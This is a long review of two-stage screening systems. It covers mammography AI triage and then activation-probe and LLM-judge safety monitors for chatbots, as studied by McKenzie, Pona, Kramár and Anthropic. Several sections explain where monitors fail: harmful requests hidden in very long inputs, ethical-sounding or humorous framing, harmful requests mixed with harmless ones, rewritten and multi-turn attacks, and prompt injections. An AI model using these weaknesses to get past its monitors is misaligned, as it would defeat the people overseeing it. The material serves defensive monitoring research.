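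A programme could make up for the lost cancers by using some of the time it saves to examine the riskiest scans. The 3% of scans with the highest scores contained 344 interval cancers, and both radiologists had rated 226 of these negative. Catching a third of the 344 would more than offset the 107 lost cancers. But a high score does not guarantee that doctors will find the cancer. Among the interval cancers in the top 1% of scans, 21 were in women whom the programme had already recalled and cleared after further tests.

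A prospective study in Córdoba, Spain, tested this kind of triage on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. An AI system, Transpara, cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% while detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The share of women recalled for tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, explains in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that the researchers evaluated every scan both with and without AI, so the women's care did not depend on it. The detection rates cannot include cancers that both readings missed, so this approach needs the same follow-up for interval cancers as MASAI.

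In 2025, Dutch researchers led by Verboom used a stricter rule, a form of selective prediction. The AI estimates both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. According to Healthcare in Europe, it clears or recalls a woman only when that uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read all other scans. On old scans, the rule found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 and recalled 2.4% of women, both similar to double reading. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the 41,469 scans included only 34 interval cancers, which is very few for checking what the AI cleared. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, the study's author said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a human reading.

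### Learning from past cases when to defer

MASAI's threshold didn't account for where radiologists do better than the AI. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns this from past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged because hospitals often can't alter an approved system, so it doesn't use the joint training described in the previous section.

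For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, then defers where the clinicians have the advantage. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much finding cancers matters relative to avoiding false alarms. If the AI would call a scan healthy, the rule is to defer when

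λ × *A* > (1 − λ) × *B*

where *A* is the share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians catch, and *B* is the share of all healthy scans that have this score and that clinicians wrongly recall.

Suppose a range of middling scores contains 4% of all cancers and 10% of all healthy scans, and clinicians catch half of the cancers and wrongly recall 3% of the healthy women. Then *A* is 2% and *B* is 0.3%, so with equal weights CoDoC defers to the clinicians. If a range of very low scores contains 0.1% of all cancers and half of all healthy scans, the same clinician rates make *A* 0.05% and *B* 1.5%. CoDoC leaves these scans to the AI unless finding cancers is weighted at least 30 times as heavily as avoiding false alarms.

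Few past cancers fall at any one score, especially a low one, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. With a large set of past cases, smoothing worked no better than directly searching for the best thresholds, but with a small set it did better on new cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the recorded scans of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Compared with double reading of every scan, using CoDoC to choose between the AI and double reading cut false positives by 25% and radiologists' work by 66%, without missing more cancers. With another setting, it raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI gave many false alarms, although it was not given their ages. The test assumes clinicians would give the same verdicts in practice, but they might read scans differently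 if they knew the AI had been unsure.

Long follow-up matters in such tests because it reveals cancers that clinicians missed. In another of the datasets, from New York, a case counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days of the scan. Clinicians there appeared to catch 96.7% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading in Britain. But doctors rarely biopsy a breast that looks healthy, so the New York figure probably leaves out most of the cancers they missed.

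Sometimes no rule based on the AI's score can help much. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial tuberculosis detectors. For the other two, which were the most accurate, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible rule directly to the test answers, and even that barely improved on the AI alone.

### New sites and scanners

Dvijotham and colleagues also tried the AI from the British test at an American screening centre whose patients it had not been trained on, and the AI alone became less accurate. They then fitted a new deferral rule to 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, and tested it on 8,981 others. At one setting, CoDoC caught 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the centre's radiologists and 48.3% for the AI alone, and it needed 55% fewer human readings than having a radiologist read every scan. They report that even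 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the AI and the radiologists.

This is encouraging for a hospital that knows its patients or equipment differ and has local diagnoses with which to refit the rule. But because the researchers refitted the rule, the test does not show what happens when inputs change and nobody notices. The old rule would keep clearing scans in the score range where the AI used to be reliable.

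Hovda and colleagues compared makes of scanner directly and found that the AI's AUROC for separating scans with cancer from those without was 0.927 for Siemens, 0.921 for Hologic, 0.900 for Philips and 0.895 for GE. Different centres used different scanners, so the gaps may partly reflect the patients or local practice. AUROC ranged from 0.896 to 0.937 across the ten centres.

Differences between studies are much larger. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, puts the average AUROC of AI reading alone at about 0.89 but predicts anything from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. It concludes that a screening programme has to validate an AI system locally before relying on it. AUROC alone isn't enough for that, because it measures how well the AI ranks scans, not how many cancers fall below a particular threshold. A programme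 that plans to clear scans without a human reading them needs that number, including interval cancers, for its own patients and scanners.

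## A cheap safety monitor that calls a stronger one

Screening programmes run a separate AI system on every scan, but a company that monitors its own chatbot can run a first stage with very little extra computation, because the chatbot has already processed the conversation. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a monitoring cascade from such a probe and a language-model judge, a second model that reads and classifies the conversation.

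### What the probe learns to detect

The cascade screens for *high-stakes* conversations, whose text indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. This category is wider than hazardous inputs because it includes ordinary requests for medical or investment advice as well as requests for help with a crime.

McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the training data. It generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and wrote messages that someone in each situation might send. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped messages with a rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, which left about 8,000.

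The probe reads layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, the model that talks to the user. The design that did best in development learns to give each token a score for how high-stakes it looks and a weight for how much that score should count. The probe's output is the weighted average of the scores, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The token scores and weights make some of the probe's mistakes easy to understand. In one message about a signal jammer, the probe scored "jammer" as high-stakes but gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the message as low-stakes.

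The researchers tested on six existing datasets, including medical notes, chats with harmful requests and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too. The researchers again removed the unclear cases and balanced each dataset so that half its examples were high-stakes.

The probe's AUROC averaged 0.916, slightly below the 0.929 of Llama-3.3-70B prompted to act as a judge. The probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 140 billion for the 70-billion-parameter judge.

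At a usable threshold, detection was much weaker than one would expect from the AUROC. With false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best judge 55%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap on the same benchmark. A monitor that combined activations with the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64.2% of high-stakes inputs at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first stage could accept 20% to 40% false alarms, because each one only triggers a call to the judge. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the judge would then read 20% to 40% of all traffic.

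### Escalating the middle of a batch

In their experiments, the probe scores every conversation in a batch, and the cascade sends the judge the *k*% whose scores rank closest to the batch's median. The final score for those conversations is the average of the probe's and the judge's scores. The rest keep the probe's score.

McKenzie and colleagues treat a probe score close to the median, rather than close to 0.5, as a sign of uncertainty because the probe is poorly calibrated. On most of the datasets it underestimates the stakes, so it tends to err by clearing conversations that the judge should see.

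Escalating 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge gave about the same AUROC as running the judge on all of them. The cascade typically matched judges that were better than the probe while using a third to a half of the compute. Even some judges that did worse than the probe improved the combined result, which suggests that the probe and the judge make different mistakes.

This routing depends on the balanced test data. When half of the conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation falls roughly on the boundary between the two classes. If only one in a thousand were high-stakes, the median conversation would be ordinary, and the judge would mostly review other ordinary conversations. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this routing for a real deployment, where a high-stakes label is meant to flag a conversation for further processing.

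Sending the highest-scoring conversations to the judge would avoid that problem, but it would still miss any dangerous conversation that the probe scores low. Such conversations are easy to write. In hand-written tests, ethical-sounding language (such as a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering") and humour sometimes lowered the score. Another prompt asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The harmless part lowered the score, and a longer harmless part might lower it further.

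### Predicting what the judge would add

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, replaced uncertainty with an estimate of how much the judge would help. For a conversation with a known label, they define the *delegation value* as

delegation value = (judge's probability for the correct label) − (probe's probability for the correct label)

The value ranges from −1 to 1. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 30% and the judge gives it 90%, the value is 0.6. If the probe gives the correct label nearly 100% and the judge gives it nearly 0%, the value is close to −1, and escalating does harm. This rule is close to optimal for two models, except that it uses their output probabilities instead of their true chances of being right.

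The correct label for a new conversation is unknown, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the delegation value from the same activations. They ran the safety probe and the judge on 1,380 labelled conversations, calculated the value for each, and fitted the second probe to those values. When the predicted value exceeds a threshold, the system sends the conversation to the judge, whose score replaces the safety probe's. The system decides on each conversation without waiting for a batch.

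They tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, with probes on the small model Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-27B as a strong judge. In one conversation, a user asked how best to damage someone's car, and the assistant explained how to force a tire iron into the sidewall of a tire. The safety probe rated this low-stakes with high confidence, while the judge rated it high-stakes with near certainty, so the delegation value was +1.00. The conversation ranked 100th of 128 by uncertainty, among the about 15 that the probe scored as safest. The batch system would have had to escalate 78% of the batch to reach it. The second probe predicted a high value, so the conversation went to the judge with a budget of only 20%.

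The opposite error also occurred. The safety probe correctly gave a wrist radiology report a low score of 0.051, but the judge rated it as almost certainly high-stakes. The report ranked 24th by uncertainty, so the batch system escalated it, which made the result worse. The second probe predicted a value of −0.66, and the report stayed with the first stage.

The same pattern appears across whole datasets. The table shows which conversations each method escalated to the strong judge with a budget of 20%.

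| Dataset | Average delegation value | Escalated by uncertainty | Escalated by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (chats with harmful requests) | +0.238 | 11.4% | 31.8% |
| MTS-Dialog (doctors talking with patients) | +0.140 | 11.3% | 31.5% |
| MTSamples (clinical notes) | +0.102 | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| ToolACE (assistants using software tools) | +0.093 | 35.3% | 7.5% |

The uncertainty-based method escalated 11.4% of conversations in the dataset where the judge helped most and 35.3% in the one where it helped least. In the first dataset, the conversations it escalated had a slightly higher average value than those the new method escalated (+0.485 versus +0.470), but it escalated only about a third as many. Weighted by dataset size, the new method called the judge for about 17% of conversations, which was less often than the uncertainty-based method did.

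With a budget of 35%, the new method beat uncertainty routing by 4.0 points in AUROC and 2.8 points in accuracy. With a weak judge that did worse than the probe on its own, the gains were 4.4 points in AUROC and 6.6 in accuracy. With this judge, the system escalated no more than about 35% of conversations, however large the budget, because further calls would have made its results worse.

The second probe is still a rough guide. For the strong judge, the rank correlation between predicted and true delegation value was only 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. The probe must therefore have given low predictions to many conversations that the judge would have corrected. Pona and colleagues also trained and tested it on the same four datasets. An unfamiliar attack could look harmless to both probes, since they read the same activations.

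### Learn-then-Test

A threshold may work well on past data by luck. Pona and colleagues set theirs with *Learn-then-Test*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) developed for any model with an adjustable setting. It ensures that the chosen threshold meets an error limit with high probability, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated.

1. The developer chooses a limit α for the true error rate, a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail, and a list of candidate thresholds. Pona and colleagues used α = 20% and δ = 10%.
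2. For each threshold, the method starts from the hypothesis that the threshold is bad, meaning that its true error rate is above α.
3. The developer runs the cascade on labelled calibration data and counts the errors at each threshold. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is good.
4. The developer tests the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, most promising first. Each one passes if its p-value is at most δ, and testing stops at the first failure.
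5. Every threshold that passed is certified, and the developer can use whichever needs the fewest calls to the judge. If none passed, the method returns nothing.

The fixed order in step 4 keeps the chance of passing a bad threshold at or below δ, however many thresholds the developer tests. This is because the procedure must pass the first bad threshold in the list before it can pass any other bad one, and the chance of that is at most δ. A developer with no good order in mind can instead test each of *N* thresholds at the stricter level δ ÷ *N*, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

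Pona and colleagues had about 555 conversations for these tests. An error rate of 20% would produce 111 errors on average, but a threshold passes only if it makes 98 or fewer, an observed rate of 17.7%. Without the test, a developer might accept any threshold with up to 111 errors. The cheapest of these to run would often have a true error rate close to 20%, so it would exceed the limit on new data almost half the time.

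That is roughly what happened. Pona and colleagues split their data at random 500 times and required an accuracy of at least 80%.

| | With Learn-then-Test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials below 80% accuracy on new data | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average share of conversations escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy on new data | 82.3% | 80.3% |

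The certified thresholds were more reliable, but they sent more than twice as many conversations to the judge. The 5.6% failure rate includes the third of trials in which the method returned no threshold and so couldn't fail. Among the remaining trials, the failure rate was 8.5%, still below the permitted 10%.

An operator who gets no certified threshold has to improve one of the models, collect more data or accept a weaker limit. Sometimes more data can't help. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that if a model's own error rate is above the limit, no later adjustment can meet the limit without heavy abstention.

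Learn-then-Test can also certify a limit on how often the cascade escalates. Pona and colleagues set the limit at 30% of conversations, and the cascade with the strong judge exceeded it in 3.0% of trials. Such a guarantee can always be met, because a cascade that never escalates satisfies it.

### Average accuracy and rare hazards

The accuracy guarantee gives little assurance that the monitor will catch rare hazards. An error rate of 20% allows 200 errors in 1,000 conversations. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so if all 200 errors fell among those 500, the monitor would miss 40% of the high-stakes conversations.

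Accuracy on balanced data also does not carry over to real traffic. A monitor that correctly classifies 98% of high-stakes conversations and 64% of low-stakes ones is 81% accurate on a balanced set, but about 64% accurate when nearly all conversations are low-stakes.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration data and later inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Pona and colleagues' trials met this condition because each one randomly split the same pool of conversations. Gao describes a test in which thresholds failed to carry over, using a software agent that reads outside material containing planted instructions. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks produced them on 18.7% and 20.0% for two versions of the monitor. With the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had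 carried out the planted instruction.

A developer can certify the miss rate itself by testing only on hazardous inputs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single language model that answers "block" or "allow". Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so there is no threshold to adjust. The researchers instead tested different versions of the model's instructions. A version passed if they could conclude from the data, with enough confidence, that it missed no more than a chosen share of attacks. They then chose the passing version that let through the most harmless inputs.

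They tried miss-rate limits of 10%, 20% and 30% with two models and two datasets of *prompt injections*, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Whenever a method certified an instruction, that instruction's miss rate on new data was within the limit. But the method that chose from a fixed set of 20 instructions certified none in 4 of the 12 cases. One dataset had only 149 attacks for certification. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, an instruction could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) and still be certified at the 10% limit. A second method, which kept rewriting the instructions to catch attacks they had missed, certified an instruction in all 12 cases.

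These limits are far too loose for a filter against serious harm, and tighter ones need many more examples. If a filter misses none of *n* hazardous examples, the developer can certify a miss rate of at most α, with failure probability δ, when

*n* ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, a limit of 1% requires 299 hazardous examples. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample would need about 299,000 requests to include that many, so in practice developers would have to collect attacks deliberately.

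Jawad and colleagues warn that the certificate can become invalid if the attacks, the users or the judge model change, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. They also tested attackers who could try up to 100 variations of each attack. Two ordinary optimised instructions eventually let through at least one variation of about 80% of the attacks. An instruction certified at the 10% limit never let through more than 7%. However, that result rests on only 30 attacks, and the same instruction blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

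### Guarantees for other cascades

Some guarantees cover only the inputs that a cascade answers. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used a cascade of three language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each model either answers or passes the pair to a stronger one, and if the last model's confidence is also too low, the cascade abstains. For summaries, they required 90% agreement with people, and thresholds chosen with a statistical test achieved this in 90.8% of trials. Single models with thresholds chosen without a test achieved it in 47.5% to 79.0% of trials.

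The result also held under a mild distribution shift, when the calibration and test texts came from different language models. But the cascade abstained on 44% of the summaries, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a small model on a device and a large one on a server. It controls the average share of kept inputs on which the small model is as reliable as the large one. Both guarantees are averages over all the inputs the cascade keeps.

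In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) control something closer to a miss rate. Their cascade checks answers with a weak verifier that uses few resources and a strong one that uses more. It accepts answers the weak verifier scores high, rejects those it scores low, and sends the rest to the strong verifier. The researchers set separate limits on the share of bad answers the cascade accepts and the share of good answers it rejects, counting an answer as bad if the strong verifier would reject it. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong verifier gave 44.2% accuracy. The cascade gave 43.1% with 46% fewer calls to the strong verifier.

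This guarantee needs no assumption about where the inputs come from, because the cascade keeps adjusting its thresholds as it runs. Whenever the strong verifier rejects an answer, the acceptance threshold rises if the weak score was above it and falls slightly if it was not. To get feedback on confident decisions too, Kiyani and colleagues send a small random share *q* of them to the strong verifier. A safety monitor would do this by sending the judge some of the conversations that the probe had cleared.

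For rare hazards, such random checks take a very long time to provide a useful guarantee. After *N* bad answers, the guaranteed limit on wrong acceptances is the chosen target plus a margin for chance, and the largest part of that margin is usually

√(2 × ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ (*N* × *q*))

With δ = 10% and random checks on 1% of confident decisions, this term falls to 5 percentage points only after about 295,000 bad answers. If one request in a thousand were hazardous, that would take about 295 million requests. Error rates may settle much sooner than the formula guarantees, as they did in Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, where the target was 15%. The limit also applies to the average over all bad answers, so the cascade could meet it while accepting every bad answer of one uncommon kind.

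## Gemini's misuse probes and the shift to long inputs

Most guarantees for a monitor assume that later inputs resemble the ones it was calibrated on, and a difference in length alone can break that assumption. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two common kinds of activation probe. The probes caught 86% and 90% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but only 1% and 12% when the request was part of a very long text. The researchers designed new probes that largely avoid this failure, and their findings informed the probes Google has added to user-facing versions of Gemini.

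### The task and the test data

The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. They check only the prompt, not Gemini's answer. The task is hard because many harmless requests look similar to harmful ones. For example, a student may ask how a famous breach happened, or a programmer may ask Gemini to look for weaknesses in code before release. Kramár and colleagues call such requests *hard negatives*.

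The training set had 3,175 prompts, including 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens) and 41 multi-turn attacks. The long test prompts combined a harmful or ordinary request with large amounts of public code. The ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on validation data. They also used the validation data to set the threshold. Neither the training nor the validation data included long prompts, so the long test prompts were a distribution shift.

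### How averaging hides a short passage

The simplest design, a mean linear probe, gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ (*w* · *x*ⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*ⱼ holds the activations for token *j*, and *w* is a list of learned weights.

Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores +5 and every other token scores −1. If the passage has 100 tokens and the whole prompt has 200, the average score is +2, and the probe flags the prompt. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9993. A harmless prompt would score −1, and real harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.0007, so no threshold can separate this prompt from harmless ones.

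An *attention probe*, the design McKenzie and colleagues used, gives more weight to the tokens that matter, but enough ordinary text still outweighs the harmful passage. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one. The score falls from about +5 to −0.4.

The table shows how often several monitors missed attacks and how often they flagged ordinary prompts. The last two monitors are language models that received the prompt and instructions for classifying it.

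| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected new design | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
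| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

On long inputs, the attention probe flagged none of the ordinary prompts and missed most of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues at one point describe the problem as too many false alarms, which is the opposite of what they found. Someone who tracked only false alarms would have thought the probe handled long prompts perfectly.

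Language models can have the same weakness. Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models tested, missed more than half of the long attacks, so a developer can't assume that every language model will work as a second stage.

### Scoring short stretches of text

The new designs replace the average over the whole text with a maximum. *MultiMax* finds the highest token score under each of several sets of learned weights, then adds those scores together. Harmless text can therefore no longer dilute a harmful passage, however long the prompt is.

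A maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would do so 59% of the time. When Kramár and colleagues applied MultiMax to a probe trained with attention weights, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

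The compromise they selected computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. McKenzie and colleagues had already tried taking the highest window average, without the attention weights. In the invented example, a window inside the harmful passage scores +5 whether the prompt has 200 tokens or 900,000. A single odd token elsewhere usually counts for less because it is averaged with the nine others in its window.

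The selected design missed 3.0% of long attacks. The percentages for the probes trained on short prompts are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean the selected design missed 7 and the mean linear probe missed 229. With so few misses, the selected design's true miss rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%, but the improvement over the older probes is far too large to be due to chance.

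The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at its own version of MultiMax. The final probe missed 4.8% of long attacks. However, AlphaEvolve scored candidates partly on long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can learn from short prompts alone.

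The new designs handle long inputs but not every other shift. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten to disguise them. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Training on long inputs instead

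As an alternative, Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in the training data for an ordinary attention probe, which then missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out.

That cost is a serious obstacle for a search like AlphaEvolve's, which trains thousands of probes, but less of one for a company that trains a single probe to guard a widely used product. The probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower overall error than the selected design (2.38% against 2.64%), and it didn't require finding the right design first.

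Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did train on long inputs in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe, for a Reflection AI model, was trained on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with software agents. The median session had about 19,000 tokens and the longest 221,000. The probe keeps a small running memory that it updates at each token, instead of averaging or taking a maximum. The labels mark which passages are harmful, whereas Kramár and colleagues labelled whole prompts.

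This probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions, with thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that checked each passage once, detected 72.7%. But language models did better than the probe at low false alarm rates on single requests outside such sessions. Whether escalation helps can therefore depend on the type of input, even within one kind of misuse.

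Training on long sessions did not remove the effect of length. In the synthetic part of the test data, both probes and language models got worse at detecting harmful passages as the preceding text got longer. Alfano and colleagues caution that only 29 sessions had as many as 128,000 tokens before a passage, and that longer sessions also differed in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

### How error weights move the threshold

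Lowering a threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so the best threshold depends on how much weight each error has. Kramár and colleagues weighted the miss rate by 5, the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic by 50, and the false alarm rate on hard negatives by 2. Leaving hard negatives aside, lowering the threshold is worthwhile under these weights only if the extra share of attacks caught is more than ten times the extra share of ordinary prompts flagged.

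The weights apply to error rates, and attacks are rare, so a missed attack still counts for much more than a false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. The right weights depend on how common attacks are and how much harm each one does.

The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. The table compares the selected design under the two weightings. Both the threshold and the choice among the 100 trained copies could change between the two.

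| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The same weights determine the overall error that Kramár and colleagues use to compare monitors. Their figures fit the formula

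overall error = (50 × *F* + 2 × *N* + 5 × *M*) ÷ 57

where *F* is the average false alarm rate on the two sets of ordinary traffic, *N* is the average on the two sets of hard negatives, and *M* is the average miss rate on the five sets of attacks.

Long attacks are only one of those five sets, so missing nearly all of them raises overall error only slightly. The attention probe's miss rate was 78 points higher on long attacks than on short ones, which added only 1.4 points to its overall error. Flagging three more of every hundred ordinary long prompts would have added about as much. With misses weighted 1, an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks had the same overall error as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 13%. A developer who picked a monitor by overall error could easily choose one that misses nearly all long attacks.

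### Clear, flag or ask

The cascade in the Gemini study runs a probe before a prompted language model and uses two thresholds. It clears the prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. For scores in between, it sends the prompt to the language model, whose verdict is final. This rule judges each prompt separately, whereas the one McKenzie and colleagues used in their experiments depends on the other prompts in the batch.

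To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model judging every labelled prompt, and sort the prompts by probe score. They then replace the language model's judgments with the probe's, working inward from the highest and lowest scores.

1. At the low end, the probe clears one more prompt, which saves a call to the language model. The weighted error rises if the prompt is an attack that the language model would have flagged. It falls if the prompt is harmless and the language model would have flagged it by mistake.
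2. At the high end, the probe flags one more prompt, and the error changes in the corresponding way.
3. The two ends don't affect each other, so the procedure always extends the one that adds less error for each call saved. It smooths the error curves first, so that one unusual prompt doesn't stop the process.

Like the delegation value of Pona and colleagues, this calculation considers whether the language model would do better, but the rule it produces still depends only on the probe's score. A smaller weight on misses also lowers the expected penalty for clearing prompts, which raises the lower threshold and leaves more attacks with the probe.

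Suppose the lower threshold is −0.5 and the upper one is +1. With the mean linear probe, the long attack from the earlier example scores −0.9993, so the cascade clears it without sending it to the language model. With the attention probe, it scores −0.4, just inside the middle band, so the cascade sends it to the language model, which may catch it. With the window design, it scores +5, and the cascade flags it immediately.

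Flash on its own caught 94% of the long attacks in the study, but it would never receive this one if the linear probe screened prompts first. Moving the lower threshold below −0.9993 would escalate the attack, but also a large share of ordinary long prompts. Those prompts are around 900,000 tokens each, which makes them the most expensive to escalate.

This is a safety bottleneck caused by length. Kramár and colleagues measured the attention probe's 87.9% miss rate with a single threshold. Some of the missed attacks might have scored in a cascade's middle band, so the rate doesn't measure how many long attacks a cascade would miss this way.

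### The cascade's result

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Flash. At the best setting, the cascade escalated about 8% of inputs (though one appendix says about 3%), and its overall error was lower than that of the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Escalating more inputs raised the error. They report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed more attacks in all five sets.

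Combining the selected probe with Flash could plausibly work better than using either alone, because they make different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts altered to get around safeguards), while Flash missed 8.7%. But Flash did better on multi-turn attacks and rewritten attacks.

The evidence for the improvement is weak, however. The error bars are wide, and those for most settings overlap. Kramár and colleagues also varied the thresholds and plotted the results on the test data. They don't consider this a problem, since they varied only one parameter. But the settings include using the probe alone and Flash alone, so the best setting on the test data can't look worse than either one. Some of the apparent gain may be luck, and a test on new prompts with the thresholds already fixed would show how much.

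The study also gives no miss rate for the cascade on any of the five attack sets. According to its introduction, the cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, but the plot cited for this shows only the overall weighted error, which can fall while misses rise. A half-point drop in the cascade's false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would cancel out a five-point rise in its average miss rate.

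The selected probe missed only 3.0% of long attacks at its single threshold. If the cascade's lower threshold is no higher than that one, the probe clears at most 3.0% of long attacks by itself. By the same reasoning, it could clear up to 42% of rewritten attacks. Counting the rewritten attacks that score below the lower threshold would show how many of the probe's misses Flash could still catch.

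## Two-stage filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Gemini study does not report how many attacks its cascade missed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two of its own cascades by paying people to defeat them and counting the successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the cascades were easier to defeat than a single classifier that read every conversation, and the final version used about 2% of that classifier's compute. This is the strongest evidence so far that a cascade can save money without weakening safety, but the comparison is based on only eight successful attacks.

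The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says in a summary of the work that it trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with.

### A first stage that cannot refuse

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, the probe can flag a prompt without running the second stage. Anthropic's first stage has one threshold and can only clear an exchange or escalate it. A false alarm at this stage therefore triggers an extra run of the second stage, and the user still gets an answer. This lets the developer set the first threshold much lower than would be tolerable if every flag led to a refusal.

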